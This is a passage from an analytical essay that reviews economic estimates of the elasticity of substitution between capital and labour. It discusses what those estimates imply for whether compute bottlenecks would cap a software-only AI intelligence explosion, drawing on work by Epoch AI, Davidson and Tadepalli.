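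Results with real data are mixed. Klump, McAdam and Willman first applied the method to annual US data for 1953 to 1998. Stewart (2018), in *Normalized CES supply systems*, repeated their analysis with different software and largely confirmed the results. He also found that when the best-fitting σ is close to one, the apparent fit is often spurious. The equations break down at a σ of exactly one, where the effects of capital productivity and labour productivity are indistinguishable.

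Canada seemed a good place for another test because Statistics Canada produces a single consistent set of productivity accounts. Stewart and Li used the accounts for 1961 to 2012 and rejected a σ of exactly one. But several quite different combinations of σ and technical change each fitted the data better than combinations close to it, and none convincingly explained the period. Stewart and Li concluded that the impossibility result still applied to these data.

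Researchers are still working on how to separate the different effects of technological change. *Disentangling neutral, directional, and complementarity effects of technological change* (Feder, 2026) uses a CES function to split the effect of technology on GDP in 32 OECD countries from 1994 to 2019 into a general improvement in productivity, a bias towards one input and a change in substitution. Any such split requires an assumption that limits how technology can change, and the results are only as reliable as that assumption.

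### Whether longer horizons give a higher σ

A firm with a ten-year-old machine may keep using it after wages rise and choose a different machine only when it wears out. Estimates based on the firm's immediate response will then understate σ. This matters for AI because someone could accept all the low estimates and still argue that they describe only the short run, when firms are stuck with their existing techniques.

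Chirinko and Mallick (2017), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, tested this by isolating slow movements in the data. They used records for a broad set of US industries that Dale Jorgenson and his colleagues had assembled. A low-pass filter, a kind of weighted moving average, removed fluctuations that complete a cycle in less than eight years. The regression then took the form

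growth of K/Y = constant − σ × growth of capital's relative price + year effects

Here Y is the industry's output, and capital's relative price is the annual cost of using capital divided by the price of output. That cost includes the price of equipment, interest, depreciation and taxes. The year effects remove anything that changed equally in every industry, including shared improvements in technology. The estimate therefore depends on whether industries where capital's relative price fell more than average also increased their use of capital more than average.

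The resulting σ was 0.406. Chirinko and Mallick then let faster fluctuations back in until the filter had no effect, and the estimate fell by 40 to 70 per cent, to between about 0.12 and 0.24. When they allowed σ to differ between industries, the combined figure rose somewhat but stayed well below one.

An earlier study by Chirinko, Steven Fazzari and Andrew Meyer removed short-run movements in a simpler way. They split data on a panel of US firms into two periods, averaged each firm's figures within each and compared the averages. Their estimate was also 0.40.

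Technology specific to one industry could still bias the filtered estimate. Suppose that machines improve most in the industries where they also become cheaper. Lower prices encourage firms to buy more machines, but if σ is below one, better machines mean that firms need fewer of them for the same output. If capital's productivity rises by c per cent for each one per cent fall in its price, the regression gives

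σ − (1 − σ)c

If the true σ were 0.5 and c were 0.2, the estimate would be 0.4. The bias here is downwards, whereas comparisons that use wages tend to overstate σ. Chirinko and Mallick tried several ways of controlling for such technology shocks, and their estimates of σ remained well below one.

Other evidence suggests that σ rises with time. The plants Raval studied had a σ of 0.21 immediately after a wage change and 0.34 in the long run. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates from 121 published studies and found that explicitly short-run estimates were about 0.4 lower, after allowing for other differences in method. But in these studies, extra time raises σ only from a very low value to a moderately low one.

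The obvious exception is work by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who fitted a long-run trend to each country's income shares and another to the price of its capital goods, then compared the trends across countries. If σ is above one, cheaper capital lowers labour's share. Oberfield and Raval report the resulting estimate of σ as 1.25.

In the CES function, each one per cent fall in the price of capital changes capital's share of income by about (σ − 1) per cent. If capital's share starts at 35 per cent and the price of capital falls by 20 per cent, the share rises to 37.0 per cent when σ is 1.25 and falls to 30.6 per cent when σ is 0.4. Anything else that raised capital's share by a few percentage points could therefore lead to a very different estimate of σ.

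Karabarbounis and Neiman found 1.25 and Chirinko and Mallick found 0.4, but both pairs tried to measure long-run responses, so the time horizon doesn't obviously explain the gap. Chirinko and Mallick object that Karabarbounis and Neiman's single trend per country discards useful information about movements over ten or twenty years. The treatment of technology seems more important. Karabarbounis and Neiman did not control for biased technical change, as Oberfield and Raval note. Countries where capital goods prices fell fastest may also have automated more, or moved more labour-intensive work abroad, for other reasons. Labour's share would then have fallen most in those countries even if σ were below one. Gechert and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Andrew Glover and Jacob Short traced the high estimate to biases in the method and argued that capital accumulation can't explain the fall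 in labour's share.

But the low estimates don't rule out a σ near one over several decades. The year effects in Chirinko and Mallick's regression remove the influence of labour-saving inventions that every industry adopts. Comparisons between zones also miss these inventions.

### Rigid techniques and flexible choices

In papers from 2003 and 2005, the economist Charles Jones proposed that σ is low for any particular technique but that the production function is close to Cobb–Douglas in the long run, when firms can choose among techniques. He drew on an idea similar to Houthakker's result about plants with fixed proportions.

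Suppose a technique cannot replace machines with workers or workers with machines. Each machine can produce up to b units of output and each worker up to a units, so K machines and L workers produce the smaller of bK and aL. Researchers discover many techniques with different values of a and b. Suppose also that both values follow Pareto distributions, in which very good techniques are rare but not extremely rare. In suitable units, the probability that a technique's output per machine exceeds b is b^(−x), and the probability that its output per worker exceeds a is a^(−z).

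To produce more than y, a technique needs b to be above y/K and a to be above y/L. If a and b are independent, we can multiply the two probabilities:

(y/K)^(−x) × (y/L)^(−z) = K^x × L^z × y^(−(x + z))

A firm that knows N techniques will use the best one. A good approximation to its output is the level that we would expect just one technique in the list to exceed, which we find by setting N times this probability equal to one. That gives

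y = N^(1/(x + z)) × K^(x/(x + z)) × L^(z/(x + z))

This is a Cobb–Douglas function, even though every technique has a σ of zero. For example, if x is 1 and z is 2, doubling the number of machines raises output by 26 per cent, because the firm can switch to a technique that uses more machines per worker. A firm that kept its old technique would gain nothing from machines it didn't have enough workers to run.

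If the same argument applies to AI research, the rigidity of today's methods does not imply a ceiling. Laboratories with abundant cognitive labour could look for methods that need far more thought and far less compute, though how quickly they could reorganise around those methods is a separate question.

The argument depends heavily on the supply of techniques. With K fixed and equal exponents, a thousandfold increase in labour raises output 32-fold only if some technique gets 32 times as much from each machine. The Pareto distribution provides one because it has no upper limit. If physics or statistics limit b, output cannot exceed that limit times K, and the ceiling returns. The same happens if the list of techniques stops growing, because extra labour cannot raise output per machine above what the best technique on the list achieves. The technique that uses machines best might also be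 unusually wasteful of labour, in which case a and b are not independent.

Oberfield and Raval note that Houthakker assumed independent Pareto distributions too, so the two results support each other less than they appear to.

Over the long run, wages and capital per worker have risen enormously without driving labour's share towards zero or one. Jones's long-run Cobb–Douglas function explains this without any further assumption, but a σ of 0.5 can also explain it if labour's productivity grows at the right rate, as in the earlier calculation. Because of the impossibility result, it is hard to distinguish the two explanations using stable shares alone. Jones's hypothesis is a good reason to doubt that an elasticity measured over eight or ten years holds over fifty, but there is much less direct evidence for a long-run σ of one than for a σ of about 0.4 over the horizons economists have measured.

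### What the combined evidence gives

Researchers use meta-regression to analyse the many conflicting estimates together. They treat each published estimate as one observation and test which study features are associated with higher or lower values.

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, collected 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87, which corresponds to a ρ between −1.22 and −0.15, and rejected Cobb–Douglas. They attribute the differences among estimates mainly to how economists model technological change.

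The range is wide for our purposes. With α at 0.5, it would put the ceiling anywhere from 1.8 to about 103.

Gechert and colleagues searched more widely, collecting 3,186 estimates from published studies covering more than 100 countries. They found the studies by searching Google Scholar and following up references and citations. For each estimate, they recorded up to 71 characteristics of the study, such as the type of data and the equation, and the work took seven months. The largest group of studies that shared a data source used the US Annual Survey of Manufactures and Census of Manufactures.

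The average σ is 0.9 if every study counts equally, but the estimates form two clusters, one near zero and one slightly below one. An average close to one therefore doesn't by itself justify Cobb–Douglas, which assumes that σ equals one. About three-quarters of the estimates are between zero and one, 21 per cent are above one, and 4 per cent are negative.

The scarcity of negative estimates suggests publication bias. Suppose that the true σ is 0.5 and that a small dataset gives results that are typically off by 0.7 in either direction. About half the results would then be near −0.2 and half near 1.2. A negative elasticity makes little economic sense, so a researcher who found −0.2 would reasonably suspect a mistake and try another specification. A result of 1.2 would look plausible. If only the plausible results are published, the published average will be too high, even though every researcher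 has behaved sensibly.

Publication bias leaves a trace. Precise studies should give results close to the true average whether or not there is any bias. Imprecise studies should scatter widely on both sides of it, but if authors and journals discard the low results, the imprecise studies that remain will have high estimates on average. Gechert and colleagues therefore fitted the equation

reported σ = σ₀ + γ × standard error

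Without publication bias, γ, the slope of the published estimates against their standard errors, should be zero. The fitted γ is 0.88, and σ₀, the estimate that a perfectly precise study would give, is 0.49. On these figures, estimates with a standard error of 0.5 average 0.93, nearly twice σ₀. Four other methods, which don't assume a straight-line relationship, gave corrected averages of 0.43 to 0.55. In one of them, a positive estimate was six times as likely to be published as a negative one.

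Another sign comes from statistical significance. By convention, an estimate differs significantly from zero if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error. If researchers reported their results whether or not they were significant, about as many should fall just above this threshold as just below it. In a very narrow band around 1.96, Gechert and colleagues found 30 results above and 9 below. They also found that researchers using certain kinds of regression more often reported estimates that were just consistent with a σ of one, but that test covered only 7 to 12 estimates, too few to support a firm conclusion.

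High estimates and large standard errors could be correlated even without publication bias, because some methods could produce both. To check, Gechert and colleagues predicted each standard error from the number of observations, which should have little to do with the choice of method. The corrected average dropped further, to 0.28, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.47. Another technique, based on the distribution of p-values, gave 0.42, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.74. The evidence for publication bias looks strong, but the size of the correction is less certain.

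Publication bias accounts for at least half of the gap between 0.9 and the final figure of 0.3, and differences in method account for the rest. Study characteristics can be combined in so many ways that choosing one regression would be arbitrary, so Gechert and colleagues used Bayesian model averaging, which combines many regressions and gives more weight to those that fit better. The next table gives some of the larger effects, each with the other characteristics held constant.

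| Choice of method | Average change in reported σ |
|---|---|
| Using the condition for labour, based on wages, instead of the condition for capital | +0.28 |
| Using a linear approximation to the production function | +0.24 |
| Comparing industries instead of countries or states | −0.19 |
| Normalising the production function | −0.28 |
| Estimating an explicitly short-run response | −0.38 |

Linear approximations usually start from a σ of one, which pulls the results towards that value. In comparisons between countries, efficiency and wages tend to rise together, a problem that Nerlove and others identified decades ago.

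The choice between the conditions for labour and capital is harder to judge. Gechert and colleagues prefer studies that use the condition for capital, partly because studies that combine several conditions give similar results. But either condition can give the wrong σ. If labour's productivity rises one for one with wages, the condition for labour gives a σ of one whatever the true value. The condition for capital can give a σ that is too low, because of the bias described above or because economists measure the price of capital poorly. If random error makes up 30 per cent of the variation in the measured price, a true σ of 0.5 will appear as 0.35. The true σ may well lie between the two kinds of estimate.

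Correcting for publication bias, preferring comparisons between industries and including the condition for capital are together enough to give an estimate of 0.3. Gechert and colleagues also calculated that a study with the best available methods in every respect would produce an estimate of 0.3, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.01 to 0.60. If such a study compared countries instead of industries, its estimate would be 0.5, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.81. They acknowledge that other economists may define best practice differently, and that a meta-analysis can correct only for problems that at least one earlier study has solved.

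The two meta-analyses differ on how much the treatment of technology affects estimates. Knoblach and colleagues consider it the main reason that US estimates differ, while Gechert and colleagues find that allowing for biased technical change makes little difference on average. Gechert and colleagues' result is surprising, given Pol Antràs's argument that assuming neutral technology pushes estimates towards one. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Gechert and colleagues attribute the large effect of normalisation to better measurement of technological change.

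Reported elasticities are also slightly higher in more recent data, by about 0.004 per year. Gechert and colleagues calculate that, at that pace, the estimates would take about 175 years to reach one.

The last table converts the main estimates to ρ. It also shows the ceiling each estimate would imply if the same σ held for research compute and cognitive labour, again with α at 0.5.

| Estimate | σ | ρ | Ceiling |
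|---|---|---|---|
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | 1.25 | 0.2 | none |
| Gechert and colleagues, uncorrected average | 0.9 | −0.11 | 512 |
| Knoblach and colleagues | 0.45 to 0.87 | −1.22 to −0.15 | 1.8 to 103 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 |
| Chirinko and Mallick | 0.40 | −1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gechert and colleagues, best practice | 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.3 |

Gechert and colleagues stopped searching in August 2018 and included only published papers, so their sample doesn't contain the plant-level estimates of Raval or of Oberfield and Raval. Those estimates, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, agree well with the corrected averages despite coming from a different method. For capital and labour over about a decade, the evidence seems to best support a σ between 0.3 and 0.6, which makes 0.7 a fairly high figure to borrow. With σ at 0.6, the ceiling would be 2.8.

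## The manufacturing figure applied to AI research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett applied Oberfield and Raval's σ of 0.7 to AI research in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Most of the essay is about the wider economy, where they expect AI to create more value by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research. They use the manufacturing figure when they discuss the most obvious exception, AI systems that improve AI software.

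### The argument for a bottleneck

Earlier work at Epoch AI treated researchers' effort as the only input to software progress. On that assumption, a software intelligence explosion looked about as likely as not. Erdil and Barnett now think the assumption is probably wrong, because researchers also need data from experiments, which require compute. If effort and compute are complements, progress on a fixed stock of chips can accelerate only until compute becomes the bottleneck. Further acceleration then requires more chips. AI systems could speed up chip production too, but only if companies used them throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably well beyond it.

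How soon the bottleneck arrives depends on σ, and Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research. They looked at other parts of the economy, where complements are common, and gave manufacturing as an example. They wrote that with a σ of 0.7, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

Factories differ from AI laboratories, but anyone who forecasts an explosion has to assume some value of σ. Forethought's main report on the subject assumed a ρ of zero, which also didn't come from measurements of AI research. If none of the available figures do, it seems reasonable to start from a field where economists have at least measured how far one input can replace another. The evidence on capital and labour mostly points to a σ between 0.3 and 0.6, so assuming 0.7 favours those who expect an explosion.

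Erdil and Barnett's other evidence is weaker. Among the areas of software they considered, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at roughly 3 to 4 times a year. This suggests that compute matters, but more compute also speeds up progress under Cobb–Douglas, where there is no ceiling. Erdil and Barnett accept that this match doesn't show how strongly compute and researchers complement each other.

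They also point out that programmers have automated much of their work, first with software libraries and then with AI coding tools, without any explosion in research. They acknowledge that this bears more on how research tasks complement each other than on compute. The argument has also dated, since by 2026 Tadepalli could cite AI companies' reports that AI was speeding up their research, though a speedup is still far from an explosion.

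Erdil and Barnett conclude that the evidence is too poor to rule out a σ of one or more in AI research. They still think people should treat a software-only explosion as unlikely unless better evidence appears.

### Where the factor of ten could come from

Erdil and Barnett don't give the calculation behind the factor of ten. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, wasn't sure how they reached it. The ceiling on how fast software can improve isn't enough to settle the claim, because the claim is about how much software improves before the acceleration ends.

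Whitfill and Wu's growth equation can supply the missing steps. In that equation, software quality A grows at a rate proportional to

A^(φ − 1) × F^λ

where F is research effort. Suppose that cognitive labour rises in proportion to A, because better software runs more AI researchers on the same chips, and that a 1 per cent rise in labour raises F by e per cent. A 1 per cent improvement in software then changes the growth rate by λe − (1 − φ) per cent. Progress accelerates only while this is positive, or equivalently while

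r × e > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ)

The return to software research, r, is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

If labour were the only input, e would be 1 and progress would accelerate whenever r was above 1. With compute as a second, fixed input and α at 0.5, the CES function gives

e = L^ρ/(1 + L^ρ)

The value of e starts at 0.5, so acceleration requires an r above 2 to begin. If ρ is negative, e then falls as labour grows. With σ at 0.7 and r at 3, acceleration ends when e reaches one third, at which point software is 5 times as efficient and research effort would be about twice today's level. The next table shows how much software efficiency improves before acceleration ends for other values.

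| σ | ρ | Improvement if r = 3 | Improvement if r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | −0.65 | 2.9-fold | 5.4-fold |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 5.0-fold | 13-fold |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32-fold | 243-fold |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024-fold | 59,000-fold |
| 1 | 0 | no end | no end |

At σ = 0.7, the improvement stays below tenfold for any r up to about 3.7. Tadepalli lists published estimates of r whose central values range from 0.8 to 4, so Erdil and Barnett's claim holds over nearly the whole range. If automation suddenly raised cognitive labour a thousandfold, the pace of progress would jump to about 4.5 times today's and then decline as ideas became harder to find.

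The same calculation makes σ look less decisive, though. Every single-figure estimate of r in Tadepalli's list is below 2. With α at 0.5 and compute truly fixed, progress would then never accelerate, even under Cobb–Douglas. The main argument against this conclusion is Davidson's, that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, in which case the second input isn't fixed.

### How 0.7 became 0.61

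Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues at Epoch AI used a somewhat lower elasticity in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the world economy. In the model, investment in chips and research makes AI systems more capable, these systems take over more tasks, and the economy reinvests part of the extra output. The parameter ρ describes how easily work on some tasks can replace work on others.

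Their example uses a ρ of −0.5 and labour spread evenly over all tasks. If AI supplies unlimited labour for a third of the tasks, total output rises only 2.25-fold, because the other two-thirds still limit it. This figure comes from the ceiling formula, with a weight of two-thirds on the scarce input.

To choose a default, they took the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that Knoblach and colleagues had estimated for capital and labour in the US economy. They converted both ends to ρ and averaged them:

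½ × (−1.22 − 0.15) = −0.69

*GATE* gives the average ρ as −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of 0.61. The exact average would give a σ of 0.59, a difference too small to matter. Averaging the two values of σ instead would give 0.66, or a ρ of −0.52. With α at 0.5, the ceiling is 2.9 at *GATE*'s default ρ and 3.8 at −0.52. Using either midpoint leaves out most of the uncertainty in the original range.

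GATE's users can set ρ anywhere from −5 to −0.2, which corresponds to σ from 0.17 to 0.83. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues imposed the upper limit as an assumption so that tasks would always be complements. They also advise users to stay within the range because extreme values can make the numerical solution unstable.

Tadepalli then used 0.61 for the substitutability of tasks within AI research, which is very different from what Knoblach and colleagues measured. He says that no estimate exists of the elasticity he needs, and notes that Davidson used 0.67 in a 2023 model and that Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh used 0.5 in 2024. Those figures also draw on estimates for capital and labour, so they are not independent support for a value near 0.6.

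To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli let σ vary uniformly between 0 and 0.83. He took the upper limit for AI research from GATE, where Epoch AI's modellers had chosen it to keep tasks complementary. He acknowledges this restriction and notes that the condition that depends on σ would hold automatically if σ were one or more.

### Why σ explains so little in Tadepalli's results

Tadepalli drew random values for six inputs 200,000 times and checked whether progress would keep accelerating with human staff and physical compute fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development.

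Learning the true value of σ would remove only 2 per cent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45 per cent for learning how fast AI systems are becoming cheaper to run at a given level of performance.

The reason is visible in his two conditions for an explosion. The first requires that AI systems become efficient quickly enough compared with the growth of research effort. Its baseline value is 1.07, barely above the required 1, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and σ doesn't appear in it. The second requires that AI systems take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. With his baseline inputs, it becomes approximately

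1.35/(1 − σ) > 1

At σ = 0.61 the left side is about 3.5, and even at σ = 0 it is 1.35, so the second condition holds at the baseline for any value of σ. σ can change the outcome only in draws where other inputs are unfavourable.

This does not show that the bottleneck argument hardly depends on σ, because Tadepalli's σ describes how well AI work replaces human work, and his model leaves out experimental compute, which he considers one of the biggest potential obstacles. Adding a fixed supply of experiments with an elasticity below one would cap research effort.

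### Davidson's argument from the ceiling

Davidson restated Epoch AI's argument as a limit on the speed of progress, using the ceiling of about 6 that follows from his rounded ρ of −0.4. Under this argument, progress could never become very fast, and it would slow down again as ideas became harder to find.

Davidson then works backward from a plausible maximum speed-up to ρ. He considers what would happen if trillions of AI researchers, each as intelligent as an AI system could possibly be, started work today with no new chips. He finds it implausible that progress would speed up less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that it would speed up less than thirtyfold. At α = 0.5, maximum speed-ups of tenfold and thirtyfold correspond to a ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2, or a σ of 0.77 and 0.83. Nearly all the economic estimates of ρ he considered, which ran from about −1.2 to −0.15, are below both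 values. He concludes that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

Once α is fixed, however, the ceiling can be calculated from ρ and vice versa. Calling a low ceiling implausible therefore amounts to calling a strongly negative ρ implausible, and the argument adds something only if the judgement about the ceiling has its own basis. Davidson bases his on a list of things that laboratories could do with abundant labour, which he worked through partly by talking to AI researchers. Laboratories could learn more from small experiments, design each experiment better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of their software.

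The ceiling can be thought of as a measure of waste. If it is 30, laboratories now get one-thirtieth of the progress their chips could support with perfect use, and if it is 5, they get a fifth. AI researchers have some idea of how much is wasted, because they have seen runs fail because of bugs and experiments that a little more thought would have made unnecessary. That knowledge doesn't come from manufacturing data, so their judgement is at least partly independent of it.

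The same test gives a sensible answer for factories. With σ at 0.43 and capital's share of cost at 0.3, a plant that hired unlimited workers but bought no new machines could raise output at most about 2.5-fold. Running extra shifts might achieve roughly that. So a low elasticity doesn't always imply a ceiling that people find absurd. Many people do find the ceiling absurd for AI research, which is some evidence that the two settings differ.

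But Davidson attaches no numbers to the items on his list, and nobody has observed a laboratory with unlimited researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Researchers have seen only modest growth in staff, which is weak evidence about the limit, since even a tenfold increase would have fairly similar effects at ρ = −0.4 and ρ = 0. His thought experiment also makes the researchers far more intelligent, not just more numerous, so part of the intuition may not concern substitution as economists measure it. His judgement deserves some weight, but it isn't enough by itself to place ρ in a range as narrow as −0.2 to 0.

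### Other routes to a ρ near zero

Besides the ceiling, Davidson's case draws on Charles Jones's idea that σ approaches one when producers have time to change techniques. An economy may need decades for this. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think very quickly could reorganise their work in days or weeks, so an outside observer might see a ρ near zero almost from the start. This assumes that finding a better way to work mainly takes thinking. If laboratories have to test new research methods on their chips, the reorganisation takes compute too.

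He also argues that there are several routes to better AI, and that a bottleneck on one need not stop the others. Suppose the usual route has a σ of 0.7 and a second route follows Cobb–Douglas, both with α at 0.5, but the second delivers only a tenth as much progress today. Researchers would not use the second route now, so estimates of σ based on today's methods would not reflect it. But it has no ceiling, and it would overtake the usual route if cognitive labour rose more than about 2,100-fold. This argument works only if at least one route has no ceiling, and a sceptic can reply that all of them eventually need large experiments to find out what works.

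A more extreme example, which Davidson tentatively credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that an unlimited number of AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This would let them simulate any experiment without using research compute, so a negative ρ can't be correct in the absolute limit. Davidson calls this a toy example and accepts that it isn't feasible. AI researchers themselves run on chips, and simulating an experiment this way would presumably take far more computation than running it.

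### Accepting a low ceiling

A sceptic can also accept that the maximum speed is low, which Davidson regards as a viable position. If software efficiency now improves 3- to 4-fold a year, five years of progress in one year would mean an improvement of roughly 240- to 1,000-fold, provided ideas didn't become harder to find. Someone who believes in a maximum of five times the current speed can therefore expect AI researchers to be extremely useful, and deny only that progress would keep getting faster.

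Better estimates of σ for capital and labour make the position harder to defend, because most are below 0.7. At a σ of 0.4, the ceiling is 1.6, so a sceptic who applied that figure literally would have to believe that unlimited superintelligent researchers couldn't double the pace of software progress. It seems more likely that an elasticity measured between workers and machines doesn't apply to researchers and compute over such a wide range of inputs. Davidson's range could still be wrong, because ρ could be well below −0.2 and still be far above the manufacturing estimates.

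### How much depends on α

These ceilings for AI research assume an α of 0.5, but spending data suggest other values. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would make α about 0.59. Tadepalli cites an estimate of about two-thirds. The table compares the ceilings at these values with those at 0.5 and at 0.3, the figure for US research and development in general.

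| α | ρ = −0.65 | ρ = −0.43 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.4 | 17 | 20 | 412 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 0.59 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 14 |
| 0.67 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 7.6 |

With α at 0.3, the manufacturing σ of 0.7 gives a ceiling of 17. This passes Davidson's test of at least 10, so his intuition is compatible with Oberfield and Raval's estimate. With α at two-thirds, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of only 7.6, below the level he finds implausible. Raising that ceiling to 30 would require a ρ of about −0.12.

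The spending figures for AI laboratories are rough, but they are more relevant than the average for all research, and they suggest an α above 0.5. A higher α strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion for any given σ. It also means that people who share Davidson's intuition about the ceiling should choose a σ even closer to one than his.

### Davidson's range and his probability

Davidson writes that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar predictions until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He concludes that compute is unlikely to prevent the early stages of an explosion, though he allows that compute could become a bottleneck much sooner. Under the formula, the predictions diverge earlier. With α at 0.5, a thousandfold rise in labour makes progress about 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0, a threefold difference. A 100,000-fold rise makes it about 20 and 316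 times as fast, respectively.

A factor of three matters under his own definition of an explosion. He requires effective training compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, to grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. At today's pace of 3- to 4-fold a year, software improvements would take about 8 to 10 years to achieve this. An explosion therefore requires software to improve at least 8 to 10 times as fast as today, on average, for a year.

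At ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold rise in labour is barely enough for an explosion and leaves no margin for ideas becoming harder to find. At ρ = 0, the margin is comfortable. With σ at 0.7 and α at 0.5, the ceiling of 5 rules out an explosion. Davidson's judgement that a ceiling below 10 is implausible is therefore very close to a judgement that compute doesn't rule out an explosion, which is the question in dispute.

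He puts the chance of such an explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10 to 40 per cent. He calls these numbers very tentative and the paper a rough research note, and he isn't sure he disagrees with Epoch AI about the final conclusion. Erdil and Barnett gave no probability, but his range is compatible with calling an explosion unlikely.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden later simulated less extreme outcomes in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), again with compute held constant. They think AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as its recent pace, and possibly more than 10 times, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works. They warn against trusting the exact numbers. Recent AI progress came from extra hardware as well as software, so tripling its pace through software alone means software progress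 at 6 times its recent pace. That is above the ceiling of 5 that the manufacturing figure implies when α is 0.5, so the choice of σ matters even for speedups far short of an explosion.

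## Estimates from research and development instead of production

Data on research might be a better starting point than data on factories for estimating ρ in AI research. Two groups of economists have estimated σ from research data. One studied research and development (R&D) across the US economy and found a σ slightly above the manufacturing estimate of 0.7. The other studied scientists and compute in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, and found a σ of about one.

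### Research capital in the US economy

Most economic models of research treat researchers as the only input. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, added a second input, research capital, which they describe as ranging from computing facilities to the Large Hadron Collider. They found no long official series for the total stock, so they built one for 1968 to 2019 from US data on R&D investment. Each year's stock is the previous year's, less 15 per cent for depreciation, plus new investment.

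For labour, they used a monthly household survey to count people in science, engineering, computing and related occupations. The count is rough because it includes dentists and pharmacists, few of whom do research. They measured output by the number of new patent applications. They preferred this to growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs, because productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to research, such as customers moving from one firm to another.

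They estimated two equations together. One is the CES function with patent applications as Y. The other is the cost-minimisation condition, written in terms of spending:

ln(rK/wL) = constant + ρ ln(A_K K / A_L L)

As before, A_K and A_L are the productivity of capital and labour. If ρ is negative, capital's share of research costs falls when effective capital per researcher rises. The wage w comes from the household survey. Growiec and colleagues calculated r by adding the depreciation rate to the real interest rate on ten-year government bonds. This calculation leaves out changes in the price of equipment, which would be a serious omission for AI chips.

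Because they had historical data for only one country, they also had to assume how A_K and A_L changed over time. In their preferred version, researchers' productivity grows at a constant rate, which they estimate at 1.1 per cent a year, and capital's productivity follows a trend plus one long wave. The resulting σ is 0.79 (standard error 0.02), which makes ρ about −0.27. If that value held for AI research with α at 0.5, the ceiling would be 14.

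The small standard error is misleading. Growiec and colleagues had no reliable data on how research spending is split between capital and labour, so they set capital's share at one third. When they estimated the share as well, they got 0.42, σ fell to 0.76 and its standard error tripled.

The assumed wave affects the estimate more. With constant growth in both productivities, σ is 0.74, and Growiec and colleagues could not quite reject a value of one at the 5 per cent level. With more flexible growth paths but no wave, σ is 0.99, and in one of the simpler versions it is 2.53. They prefer the version with the wave because it fits the data far better. It does so largely because the wave accounts for the changing growth of patent applications, which was slow until the early 1980s, fast until the 2000s and then slow again. They note that the fast phase coincided with the spread of computers through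 laboratories, but acknowledge that firms may also have become more inclined to patent their inventions, in which case the wave partly reflects patenting habits.

Using the same wave, they repeated the analysis with other measures of inputs and output. The ceilings below use the σ in the second column and an α of 0.5.

| Measure | σ, capital's share set at one third | σ, share estimated | Ceiling |
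|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.79 | 0.76 | 14 |
| Fewer occupations counted as research | 0.84 | 0.81 | 38 |
| Official figures for R&D employment | 0.69 | 0.64 | 4.7 |
| Private research capital only | 0.79 | 0.82 | 14 |
| Highly cited patents as output | 0.75 | 0.84 | 8.0 |
| Productivity growth as output | 0.61 | 0.60 | 3.0 |

The estimates range from 0.6 to 0.84. All are below one, which supports the view that research inputs are complements, but they do little to settle how far researchers can replace compute in AI research.

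The baseline is just above the top of Oberfield and Raval's range for the manufacturing sector, and well above the 0.3 to 0.6 that the wider evidence on capital and labour supports. This does not establish that research is more flexible than manufacturing, because a difference in method can easily move σ by 0.2 or more. Raval compared plants that faced different wages in the same year, whereas Growiec and colleagues followed one economy through time.

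### What counts as research capital

A more basic problem with applying this σ to compute is that most of the "capital" in the estimate is accumulated spending on earlier researchers. The US national accounts measure investment in R&D by the cost of research projects, including researchers' pay, which makes up around 70 per cent of US research spending. Only a small part of this capital can therefore be computers. The estimate reflects how new researchers combine with the results of past research more than how they combine with equipment.

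Research capital also grew faster than research labour, by 3.4 per cent a year compared with 2.1 per cent, so capital per researcher roughly doubled over the half-century. In a software intelligence explosion the ratio would move in the opposite direction, with compute per unit of cognitive labour falling perhaps a thousandfold.

Other economists had found that ideas are getting harder to find, because ever more researchers produce about the same rate of productivity growth. Growiec and colleagues think the real constraint is a shortage of research capital, which hiring more researchers cannot fix. This is much like the argument for a compute bottleneck. But they speculate that the most promising kind of research capital may be AI algorithms, which in the compute debate supply cognitive labour, the input that would become abundant.

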